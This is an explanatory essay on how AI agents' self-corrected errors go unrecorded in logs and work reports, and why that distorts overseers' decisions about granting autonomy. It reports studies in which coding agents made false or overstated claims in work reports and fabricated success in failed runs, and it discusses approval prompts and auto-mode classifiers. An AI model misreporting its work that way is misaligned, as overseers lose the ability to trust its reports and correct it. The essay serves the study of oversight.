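# Unrecorded self-repairs by AI agents and the evidence for granting autonomy

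## What an unrecorded self-repair is and how agents gain autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools that let it edit files, run commands, send messages or change database records. Agents make mistakes and often correct them before anyone looks. An unrecorded self-repair is a correction that an agent, or the software around it, makes without human help and that does not appear in the record an overseer relies on. An overseer is anyone who decides how much the agent may do alone, such as a user, team, company or regulator. If the record leaves out the repairs, the agent seems to make fewer mistakes than it does, and the overseer may give it more freedom as a result.

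In February 2026 Neural Newscast, an AI-assisted podcast, retold a small example from a thread on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. An agent with the username Zode had four calendar invites to send for its user, whom the podcast calls V. Three were routine. On the fourth the agent misread the time zone, which would have put a client call at three in the morning. It caught the mistake, switched to a fallback and produced a correct invite within eight seconds, and V saw four green checkmarks.

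The story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The podcast provides no log of the run, and Moltbook posts are a poor guide to what agents do. Fortune (2026) quoted Ethan Mollick, who studies generative AI at the Wharton School, as explaining that language models were trained on Reddit and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment full of AI tropes.

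### Errors, failures and repairs

An error is a wrong step in an agent's work, even if something later corrects it. A failure is an error that goes uncorrected and affects the outcome. Zode's misreading was an error but never became a failure. In *The 11 AM Phantom*, RockBot (2026), an agent that posts on the developer Rockford Lhotka's blog, reports that it scheduled four meetings at the wrong time and told its user something untrue about the work. Those errors reached the user, so a count of failures would include them.

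*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines an error as an incorrect system state that may lead to failure, and a failure as a departure from the service the system should provide. In one of its recorded runs, an agent on Delta Air Lines' website selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field (step 3) and typed "SEA" into it (step 4). The agent recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the site at step 8 to resume the query, but someone who saw only the answer to the query would not know about the error or the repair.

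An agent can get past an error without noticing it. Duan and colleagues imagine an agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet keeps switching between the two pages. Eventually it picks the right product, without ever recognizing that it was stuck in a loop. They count this as self-recovery, but an agent told to report every mistake it corrected would have nothing to report.

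An agent can repair an error without finishing the task. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from their own errors, scores repair, task completion and whether the agent told the user separately. In its tasks with a simulated user, an agent gets credit for a complete recovery only if it tells the user about the error, either before or after fixing it. By that standard, an assistant that sent a wrong invite and replaced it without telling the user would not have fully recovered, even if the final calendar was correct.

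Their examples also show why such errors are easy to miss. If an agent enables roaming on the wrong phone line, the tool returns a success message because the command worked, even though the user asked for a different line. A search of the records for error messages would not find the mistake.

Other repairs involve no judgement by the model and are made by the scaffold, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, retries them and stores the log. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model emits a tool call, the client software runs it and appends the result as a message, and the next request to the model includes the whole history. A failed call therefore reaches the model only as text in that history. What the agent should do next depends on the fault. A dropped connection will probably clear, while an empty required field needs a new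 value. The agent can't fix a permission denial, so it should stop and tell the user.

A scaffold can handle a dropped connection itself by repeating the call until it succeeds, so the model never receives the failed result. Duan and colleagues include such built-in retries in self-recovery. But a retry is a repair only if the first attempt had no effect. If a payment went through and only the acknowledgement was lost, the retry makes a second payment.

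### Who can see the repair

Two documents usually describe an agent's run. The log is the scaffold's step-by-step record, including the tool calls and their results. The work report is the agent's own account, written for the user, of what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so the work report often becomes their main account of what changed. Later agents that pick up the work in a fresh session also depend on such records.

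A report can leave out a repair and still be true in every sentence. This makes an unrecorded repair a different defect from the false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues study. In one of their cases, an agent announced that its change to a database set-up would ensure that the necessary tables existed, while its routine was discarding every command meant to create them. In V's case, the claim "All four invites are on the calendar" was true, and a checker that compared each claim with the log would have passed it. A report also cannot mention everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that coding agents' reports referred to about one executed action in eleven, and it notes that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

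Whether a repair is unrecorded therefore depends on the reader. Zode's fallback may well have left a trace in a log, where an engineer with access could count it, but V, who looks at the calendar, would not see it. Other repairs leave no record for anyone. A model may correct a misreading in reasoning that the scaffold does not store, or the scaffold may retry a call without recording the first attempt. Some records mention a repair too vaguely to be useful, as when a work report ends with the statement that the agent "fixed a few issues along the way". The reader learns that something went wrong, but not how many times or whether a customer's data was involved.

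Such gaps can come from sensible engineering. Temporal is a general workflow engine, software that runs multi-step jobs and restarts the steps that fail. According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, the service writes a start entry and a completion entry when a step succeeds, and schedules another attempt when a step fails in a way that allows a retry. An answer on the company's community forum, *When does Temporal write the ActivityTaskStarted event into workflow history?*, says the service holds back the start entry until the step succeeds or runs out of retries because a separate entry for every failed attempt would clutter the history, which is limited to 50,000 events. The start entry includes the number of attempts, according to a second forum answer, *Activity started without corresponding event in execution history*. So a step that failed twice and then worked leaves one start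 entry, marked as attempt three, and one completion entry. An overseer can count the retries from that, but can't tell from the number alone whether a failure was a dropped connection or a malformed request.

These gaps need different remedies. An overseer can find a repair in an unread log by reading the log, or by paying someone to read a sample. Reading can't recover a repair that was never recorded, so the only remedy is to change what the scaffold stores before the next run.

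### The decisions that rest on the record

In Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, autonomy is the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. The essay sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
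|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over its work |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in for blockers, missing passwords and consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

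A consequential action changes something outside the agent's scratch work, such as a database, a message or a payment. The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. If that is right, someone has to decide how much autonomy an agent gets, and they need evidence to decide.

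Individual users often decide how much autonomy to grant an agent by keeping or turning off approval prompts, the messages in which the agent asks permission before it acts. Turning them off moves the user from approver towards observer. Prompts also show the user some of the agent's mistakes before they take effect, including ones the agent would have corrected a moment later. Without prompts, the user has only what the log and the work report contain, and at level 5 only the logs.

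An organisation faces the same choice on a larger scale when it raises an agent's permission level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out an ExxonMobil framework that separately rates what each agent can do and what the company allows it to do. The allowed level cannot exceed the capability rating, and it also depends on the possible impact, who is accountable and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. At the third of five allowed levels, an agent carries out multi-step work under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or protected by some other safeguard. At the fourth, people set goals and limits in advance and no longer approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.

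Giving an agent more autonomy can remove both the supervisor and the ability to undo its actions, which is why the errors it repairs matter to that decision. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a version-controlled repository, where people can roll the work back, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where they cannot. The coding agent's history may show no mistakes because it reverses its own bad changes within seconds. The same rate of first mistakes would be alarming in the chemical plant, but an organisation that sees only the finished commits cannot know that rate.

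A developer who judges an agent ready for release decides for people who have not yet used it. Much of the evidence for this decision comes from benchmarks that count completed tasks. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and they sketch a test to support them. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and it is rated level 5 if its success rate reaches a set threshold. If it falls short, the tester increases user involvement each round until it passes. Such a test measures how much help the agent needs, but it does not distinguish an agent that made no errors from one that made ten and repaired them all, because both completed the task.

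Success on a task can hide unrepaired errors, which are worse than hidden repairs. Dokme and colleagues restarted agents from points just after a real error, in several simulated environments. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, 84 of these runs passed the task's own success test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some runs. That part of the study used only open-weight models, so the proportion may not carry over to the strongest agents, but a success test can miss a remaining error whichever model is used.

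### How users of Claude Code extend autonomy

The first of these choices, the user's, is the best understood because of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company analysed millions of interactions from its coding agent, Claude Code, and its public API, which customers use to build their own agents. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but can examine only single tool calls in the API. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approval, meaning that the agent acted without asking. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

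More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work from the agent's start to its stop. Anthropic interprets this as users switching, as they gain experience, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs redirecting. Consistent with this, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of cases.

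There are other explanations, several of which Anthropic raises. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users gradually changing that setting. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more input. Software is also unusually easy to test, and the pattern may not hold where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. People who dislike how an agent behaves are also unlikely to stay for 750 sessions, so the curve may partly compare different kinds of people.

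The main limitation for the question of unrecorded repairs is that the published figures cover approvals and interruptions, but not whether users saw the errors that the agent repaired. Two developers might both switch to auto-approval after 200 sessions, one after watching the agent make and correct dozens of errors in the terminal, and the other after reading only its final reports. They would look identical in the data, even though the first knows something about the agent's errors and its ability to recover, while the second knows only how the work turned out.

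The rise in interruptions is evidence against the bleakest reading, that experienced users have stopped watching. But people can only interrupt a problem that lasts long enough for them to react, and an eight-second repair is over before then. To find out how repairs affect trust, a researcher would have to compare users who saw them with users whose agents made the same repairs out of sight, and check which group gave up the prompts sooner. The result is hard to predict, because watching an agent recover could reassure people as easily as it could worry them.

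The default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user and blocks those it flags as dangerous. In October the company said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans. Many people therefore no longer have to decide to give up approval prompts.

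A long history of approved actions is weak evidence that a person examined them. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

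Auto mode also adds a new source of repairs. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer approach by itself, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Some of those blocks will have been false alarms, but when the blocked command was a mistake, the scaffold and the agent together repaired an error that a user returning to the finished code may never learn about.

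## How often agents repair errors and what their reports leave out

A count of blocked commands includes only the mistakes that a classifier stops. Finding the errors that an agent makes and then fixes by itself requires reading its runs step by step. Some research groups have done this for benchmark runs, and others have compared agents' work reports with what the agents did. They found that repairs are common and that reports give little detail, but it is harder to tell how many repairs an overseer hears about.

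### Repairs inside successful runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that checks only whether the machine's final state passes a set of tests. Seven models attempted 89 tasks, each under three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the errors in each run, and human annotators reviewed the run and decided the final labels. In 71% of the 610 successful runs (about 433), the agent had recovered from at least one error. An overseer who saw only the test results could not have distinguished these runs from error-free ones.

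The 71% is the share of successful runs with at least one repair, and a run with nine repairs counts the same as a run with one. It is therefore different from the recovery rate, which is the share of errors that get repaired. The other 1,184 runs failed, and Zhao and colleagues traced each failure to a decisive error. Adding these to the successful runs with repairs gives roughly 1,617 runs with at least one error, of which about 27% succeeded. So although the agents repaired something in most of their successful runs, they were not especially good at completing a run successfully after an error.

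Visible signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one such sign before the run became unrecoverable in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts.

Some errors give no sign when they happen. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a repository's directory, and the command failed without a message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong directory. Nothing exposed the mistake for 21 steps, until another command failed at step 23.

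Zhao and colleagues collected runs from May 2025 onward, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are old by the standards of late 2026. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45% depending on the model and scaffold. Newer models probably make fewer errors per step, but they also take on longer tasks, which leaves more room for errors, so the 71% figure could now be higher or lower. The published agreement between annotators is high, but it was measured on the failed runs, and the 71% figure comes from the successful ones.

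In more recent work, Duan and colleagues also report quick repairs. Agents recovered from a substantial share of their errors. They typically recognised an error about one step after making it, and the median recovery took two steps.

Other recent results are much less encouraging. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents develop features over successive stages, found that agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. When an agent ended such a stage with its own tests passing, its work passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on a later version of Terminal-Bench. The agents almost always checked their work, but many errors remained after the checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

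These findings are compatible if agents catch errors mainly soon after the evidence appears. A wrong command, for example, often produces an error message immediately. A *FeatureArc* agent starts each new stage after finishing the previous one, so any errors left from the earlier stage are ones it was bad at catching. A high recovery rate within a task is therefore a poor guide to what happens to errors that remain after the task ends.

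### How much of a run the report mentions

Most users rely on the work report to learn what happened in a run. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions from developers who agreed to have them recorded. They could make the comparison in 5,115 sessions, using this measure:

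omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

On average, reports left out 90.6% of the actions in the log, and the median was 94.9%. In a second test, a language model read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log, such as reading, writing and running commands. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The method limits how high coverage can be. A language model split each report into claims, and each claim could match at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. At those lengths, a report can cover no more than 6.8% of the actions, however candid the agent is. A sentence saying that the agent had updated six configuration files might count as covering only one edit. The 9.4% therefore largely measures how much shorter reports are than logs.

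A second weakness biases the figure in the opposite direction. When simple rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model decided whether the log supported it. On 99 such claims, the model found support for 67%, while a human coder found support for 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion about how many claims were false, but they keep the omission figure because a lenient matcher can only undercount omissions.

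Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines written by the agent. An overseer can therefore learn little from how much a report leaves out about whether the work went badly.

The omission rate also doesn't measure how often agents leave out their repairs, and it isn't evidence that an agent meant to conceal anything. Many of a coding agent's actions are file reads and searches, which users don't need to hear about. If a session of 59 actions includes one wrong edit and one edit that corrects it, a report that mentions four actions has the same omission rate whether or not the correction is among them. Agents may report far more than 9.4% of their repairs if they tend to single out notable events, or almost none if they describe only the finished work.

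Reports may leave out repairs more often than other actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types. They scored each report by how much of its sequence appeared, in order, in the agent's stated plan, minus how much appeared in the log. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the score tended to be higher when the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Agents often depart from their plans when they make and repair errors, so a report that follows the plan instead of the log would leave out both the error and the repair.

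That last step is a conjecture, since the study did not label errors or repairs. The correlation may also come partly from how the two quantities are measured, because both depend on the same log. A log with few types of action will tend to match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both the measured departure from the plan and the drift score. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but not for the variety of actions in them.

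### What a reader can recover from the report

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach and asked readers questions. It used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python repositories. An agent worked through each task in four stages: investigating the issue, writing a fix, running tests and reporting the results, and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record of the run and wrote questions about them, with reference answers. A model acting as the reader then answered the same questions from different material.

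| What the reader had | Score on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal history | 73.6% |
| The full record, including tool calls and reasoning | 92.7% |

The agent itself scored 93.6% when asked directly, so it could have supplied nearly all of the missing information to a user who knew what to ask.

The gap remained even when the agent fixed the issue. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed a fix, report readers scored 57.1% at the final stage and full-record readers scored 91.9%, a difference of 34.8 points. By then the agent had explicit instructions to report its test results and assess the remaining risk, so these reports may well be more informative than the ones users ordinarily get.

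One of the cases is an unrecorded self-repair in the strict sense. An agent working on pytest, a testing tool, wanted to compare its fix with the original code. It backed up its changed files and restored the originals, but the shell crashed before any test ran, leaving the working files without the fix. The agent restored the fix from the backups and completed the comparison. Its reports gave the final result but left out the crash and the recovery. When asked about the failed attempt, the report reader gave no correct answer in three tries, while the full-record reader was right all three times.

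Xu and colleagues sorted the questions into ten categories. The gap was widest on the 437 questions about failures, where the agent outscored the report reader by 82.3 points. Since the agent could score at most 100%, the report reader scored at most 17.7%. Adding an ordinary progress summary to the reports narrowed the gap by only 1.3 points. The 82.3-point gap is the closest published figure to a measure of unreported repairs, but the category is broader than repairs. It may include failures that the agent never repaired, and some questions may ask for details that a reader doesn't need in order to know that a repair took place.

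Readers lost information mainly because reports described events in too little detail, and less often because reports left events out. Two people examined a sample of 195 facts that report readers had failed to recover, then weighted the sample to represent all the lost information. One person attributed 55% of the loss to events mentioned with too little detail and 42% to events not mentioned. The other attributed 59% and 34%. For example, one report said that the agent had used a fake version of a database program for testing, but did not identify the two scripts involved or explain what each one did.

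Xu and colleagues then tried to improve the reports in 99 cases of this kind. Adding another mention of the event changed readers' scores by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding evidence from the run raised scores by 18.9 points compared with adding the extra mention. That gain may be overstated, because the researchers could see the questions and reference answers when they selected the evidence, and some of it closely resembled the answer. Without the 11 cases with the most overlap, the gain was 13.8 points.

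A brief mention of a repair, such as "The first baseline run crashed and I reran it", lets an overseer count the repair but not judge whether the error could have done damage. To judge that, the overseer needs to know what the agent did wrong, what the action changed and how long the change lasted. A record could therefore mention every repair and still be useless for deciding whether to let the agent work where its actions can't be undone.

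The size of the gap depends on the questions. Xu and colleagues had a model, HY4-preview, write them from the full record, so a reader with that record was bound to do well, and some ask for details that no supervisor would want. The gap was still 36.1 points on a sample of 125 questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision. HY4-preview also did the tasks, answered the questions and did much of the grading, but a DeepSeek model that repeated the measurement on the same runs found a similar gap of 39.8 points. The 37 tasks were not randomly selected and included relatively few hard ones. In an expanded set of 76 tasks, the gap was 43.8 points. No human supervisor took part as a reader, so the scores do not show what a busy person would notice or remember.

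### Omission, insufficient detail and false claims

A report can fail its reader by leaving an event out, by describing it too vaguely or by misstating it. An overseer needs a different check for each. The pytest agent could have written any of these sentences:

| Defect | Possible wording | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I compared the fix with the original code." | Find the crash only by reading the log |
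| Insufficient detail | "I compared the fix with the original code after some shell trouble." | Count a problem, but not judge how serious it was |
| False claim | "The comparison ran without any problems." | Catch the claim by checking it against the log |

False claims are common too. Yang and colleagues drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 reports of completed work or findings. One researcher compared the claims with the preceding records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). The figure describes this sample of public projects, and the sample's true rate could be higher because some claims could not be settled and extraction may have missed others.

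Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported that it was done. It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Users may notice some kinds of false claim more readily than others, so the proportions in ordinary reports may differ.

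A false claim of success hides a failure and makes the failure rate look lower than it is. An omitted repair doesn't change the failure rate, but it makes the raw error rate look lower. The two defects may also tend to occur in different runs, because an agent whose repair worked can truthfully report success. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable.

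Tools that look for false claims will therefore miss most unrecorded repairs. That includes Yang and colleagues' detector, although it found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample. They also warn that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims would favour omission. An agent can most easily avoid a false claim about a repair by not mentioning the repair.

### Why developer complaints are a poor guide to repairs

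*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a large study of real sessions, seems at first to contradict the finding that agents often repair their own errors. The team collected 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted. A second pass discarded poorly supported cases. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 1,504 reached a visible resolution in the conversation. The agent corrected itself in only 2.99% of those, or about 45 episodes. In 91.49%, it made the correction after the developer objected, and in the rest the developer took over.

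The figure is low largely because Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. This excludes errors that the agent repaired before the developer saw them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors and silently repairs 900. The developer objects to the other 100. All of these are eventually fixed, but the agent fixes only three on its own initiative. This method would show a self-correction rate of 3%, although the agent repaired 903 of its 1,000 errors without help. An agent that made no silent repairs could also show a rate of 3%, so the published figure is compatible with almost any recovery rate.

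When preparing the sessions, Tang and colleagues shortened long agent turns by keeping only the beginning and the end, which would remove many repairs made in the middle. They also acknowledge that the data leave out developers who work around a problem or fix the code themselves without comment.

Agents corrected themselves more often after malformed commands and similar operational errors, at a rate of 20.21%. This must be a share of the visibly resolved episodes, although the paper describes it as a share of all such episodes. A share of all of them would be about 94 episodes, more than twice the number of self-corrections in the whole study. Tang and colleagues suggest that these errors are easier to correct because the shell or tool often exposes them immediately, which fits the difference between quick repairs within a task and errors that persist unnoticed.

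The study provides better evidence about errors that do reach developers. Agents seldom corrected those without an objection, and 22.58% of all episodes involved an inaccurate account of the agent's own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the rate of episodes per user turn fell. This evidence overlaps with the work on reports because Tang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich all used SWE-chat. Their results are therefore not independent samples of how agents behave.

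### The share of repairs that reaches an overseer

No published study appears to measure the capture rate directly. This rate is the share of self-repairs in a set of runs that appear in the record the overseer uses, so both counts have to come from the same runs. Zhao and colleagues identified repairs but did not check whether the agents reported them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched reports to actions but did not identify which actions were repairs. Xu and colleagues had both the full record and the reports, but their failure category does not separate repaired errors from unrepaired ones.

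Multiplying figures across these studies, for instance by applying the 9.4% coverage of actions to the repairs found on Terminal-Bench, would be a mistake. The agents and tasks differ, and nothing suggests that agents are as likely to report a repair as a file read.

Research on disclosure has mostly concerned errors that stay unrepaired. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives a model the result of a failed tool call and scores whether its final report is justified by that evidence. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compared agents' reports with measured damage to test databases. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report of the damage, usually because the agent had run out of its 15 allowed turns before reporting. A missing report may therefore reflect a limit in the scaffold rather than a choice by the model.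 The agents ran on small open-weight models, so the proportion may not apply to stronger ones.

Dokme and colleagues come closest to measuring how often agents report their repairs, because they recorded whether the agent told the user about the error. Without assistance, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74% of runs on their customer-service tasks, while none of the other 11 models did so in more than 6%. These percentages include runs where the agent never fixed the error. Most runs also began from a mistake that a different model had made, and an agent may report its own mistakes more or less often.

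With repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 13 of 18 errors known to be fixable. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the 18 but did not recover completely from any. A recovery can be incomplete for reasons other than a failure to report the repair, so the ten cannot all be counted as unreported repairs. The guidance also included advice on when to involve the user, which an agent in ordinary use would not have.

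The gap between 74% and 6% is wide enough that a capture rate measured for one model could be badly wrong for another. An overseer would need to estimate the rate for each agent by auditing its logs, and repeat the estimate when the model changes.

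## Which error statistics each decision needs

An overseer with a complete record of an agent's repairs would still have to decide what to calculate from it. The failure rate, which is the usual choice because failures harm users, combines how often an agent makes errors with how well it recovers from them. A change in permissions can alter one without the other.

### The failure rate as a product

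Suppose an agent takes N consequential actions, makes E errors and repairs R of them. Its raw error rate is e = E ÷ N and its recovery rate is r = R ÷ E. The remaining E − R errors are failures, so the failure rate is:

f = (E − R) ÷ N = (E ÷ N) × (1 − R ÷ E) = e(1 − r)

The agent or its scaffold must notice an error before repairing it. If d is the share of errors noticed and s is the share of noticed errors repaired, then the share of all errors repaired is r = d × s. Unnoticed errors contribute e(1 − d) to failures, and errors noticed but not repaired contribute ed(1 − s), for a total of e(1 − ds).

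Separating detection from repair matters because someone can still act on an error that the agent has noticed. An agent that cannot reverse a wrong refund can stop and tell a person about it, but if the agent doesn't notice the error, a customer or an auditor has to find it. The separation also shows whether recovery fails at detection or at repair. For example, the terminal agents that repaired only about half of the errors they detected would have had a recovery rate of about 50% even if they had detected every error.

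Lucky escapes, such as when an agent leaves a loop without noticing it, do not fit this formula. An overseer could count such an escape as a recovery, but would have little reason to expect the same luck on other tasks.

### Two agents with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical agents each take 10,000 consequential actions. Agent A makes 20 errors and repairs none. Agent B makes 400 errors and repairs 380. Both have 20 failures, a failure rate of 0.2%, but A's raw error rate is 0.2% and B's is 4%.

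Suppose the overseer gives both agents tools whose effects nobody can undo. If all of B's repairs worked by undoing something, its recovery rate drops to zero and it fails 400 times in the next 10,000 actions, while A still fails 20 times. The overseer could not have predicted this difference from their earlier failure rates.

That is the worst case for B, because some repairs happen before an error takes effect. Zode's correction of the time zone, for example, would still work if nobody could recall invites. If B caught 300 of its errors before they took effect and undid 80 afterwards, irreversible tools would leave it with 100 failures. An overseer therefore needs separate counts of the two kinds of repair.

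Other changes favour B. Suppose an unreliable new tool causes 100 extra errors for each agent, and each recovers from the same share of errors as before. A then fails 100 more times, and B fails only five more times.

| Change in the next 10,000 actions | Failures by A | Failures by B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody can undo an error, and B caught none in advance | 20 | 400 |
| Nobody can undo an error, but B catches 300 in advance | 20 | 100 |
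| B's recovery rate falls from 95% to 90% | 20 | 40 |
| A new tool adds 100 errors, with recovery as before | 120 | 25 |

The fourth row illustrates a problem that engineers knew long before AI agents. In fault-tolerant computing, the design of computers that keep working when a part breaks, "coverage" is the older name for the recovery rate, the probability that a system recovers once a fault has occurred. When coverage is high, a small drop multiplies failures. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles them, as does a fall from 99% to 98%.

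Safety engineers also use the term "diagnostic coverage" for the share of dangerous faults that a system's automatic checks detect, which corresponds to d rather than r. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, ties its safety ratings partly to diagnostic coverage.

Since r cannot be negative, the failure rate cannot exceed the raw error rate. If an organisation can tolerate failures in 0.5% of actions, A stays within that limit even if it recovers from none of its errors, provided it makes no more errors than before. B's overseer is relying on recovery, because B stays within the limit only if its recovery rate remains at or above 87.5%.

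### The case for counting only outcomes

There is a good argument for ignoring repaired errors altogether. Failures harm users, and nobody judges an accountant by the arithmetic she corrected before filing the return. Self-correction is part of competence, and an agent that has corrected itself 380 times has given more evidence of that competence than one that never has.

Counting an agent's errors can also penalize normal work. Programmers run code to find out whether it works, and they sometimes write a test they expect to fail before writing the feature that makes it pass. An agent that tries a command, reads the error message and tries another may be using the fastest and safest method available. If failed commands counted against the agent, its developers would have a reason to make it more timid or to keep the failures out of the log.

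This argument holds when the new setting preserves the conditions that made repair possible. Signs of the error must still appear early enough for the agent to react before anyone relies on the result, and the agent must have the permissions and time to fix it. A coding agent that moves from one version-controlled repository to another with similar tests and review probably meets these conditions. Its failure rate is then the right summary, and it would make little sense to prefer A to B.

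The argument fails when the decision removes one of those conditions. B's failure rate was measured where B could undo its actions. If an agent corrects its emails only after sending them, that ability won't carry over to a task where recipients act on the first message. Similarly, the arithmetic errors the accountant corrects would matter if her employer asked her to do the sums live on a trading floor.

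The overseer needs to know how much of the agent's past success depended on repairing its own errors and which of those repairs would still work, but doesn't need a count of every failed command.

### What a repair leaves behind

Even a successful repair can have a cost. If an unrepaired error costs H and a repaired one costs h, the expected cost per action is:

e[(1 − r)H + rh]

Suppose an unrepaired wrong payment costs a company $100, and a repaired one costs $2 in fees and staff time. A's 20 failures cost $2,000. B's 20 failures cost the same, but its 380 repairs add $760, so B's errors cost 38% more than A's even though the two have the same failure rate.

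The severity of errors can matter far more than their frequency. B's 380 repaired errors might be a minor nuisance if they were missing fields in internal tickets, but if they were messages that sent one customer's data to another, apologizing for each one would not make the agent safe. An overseer should therefore calculate rates separately for different kinds of action, since a few dangerous errors would be hard to notice in an average that included hundreds of harmless ones.

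The time until repair matters because other people and systems can act on an error in the meantime. A wrong price may affect nobody if it lasts eight seconds, but may affect every customer who orders if it lasts a day. Counting steps is a poor substitute for measuring clock time, because an agent can take five steps in a few seconds or spend an hour waiting for a single command.

A repair may also fix its target and damage something else. An agent might restore a database from a backup and lose the entries that other people made after the backup. A count of repaired errors would miss this loss, so the record of such a repair needs to include the state of the system afterwards.

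### Whether repaired errors predict failures

Even where repair remains possible, data on repaired errors would be useful if they predicted later failures. The best long-run evidence on whether they do comes from computer memory. Memory in most servers stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct small errors, usually without interrupting the software. An error too large to correct typically forces the machine to shut down. Correctable errors resemble an agent's self-repairs, and uncorrectable ones resemble its failures.

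*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) covers most of Google's servers over nearly two and a half years. Each year, about a third of the machines had at least one correctable error, and 1.3% had an uncorrectable one. A memory module was 27 to more than 400 times as likely to have an uncorrectable error in a month with correctable errors as in a month without them, depending on the type of machine. Between 65% and 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a correctable one in the same month.

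Yet a correctable error was a weak reason to replace a module. The chance that an uncorrectable error would follow was only 0.1% to 2.3% per month, so early replacement would have discarded many modules that were not about to fail. More elaborate prediction methods did not do much better. The study concludes that early replacement would be worthwhile only where downtime is very expensive.

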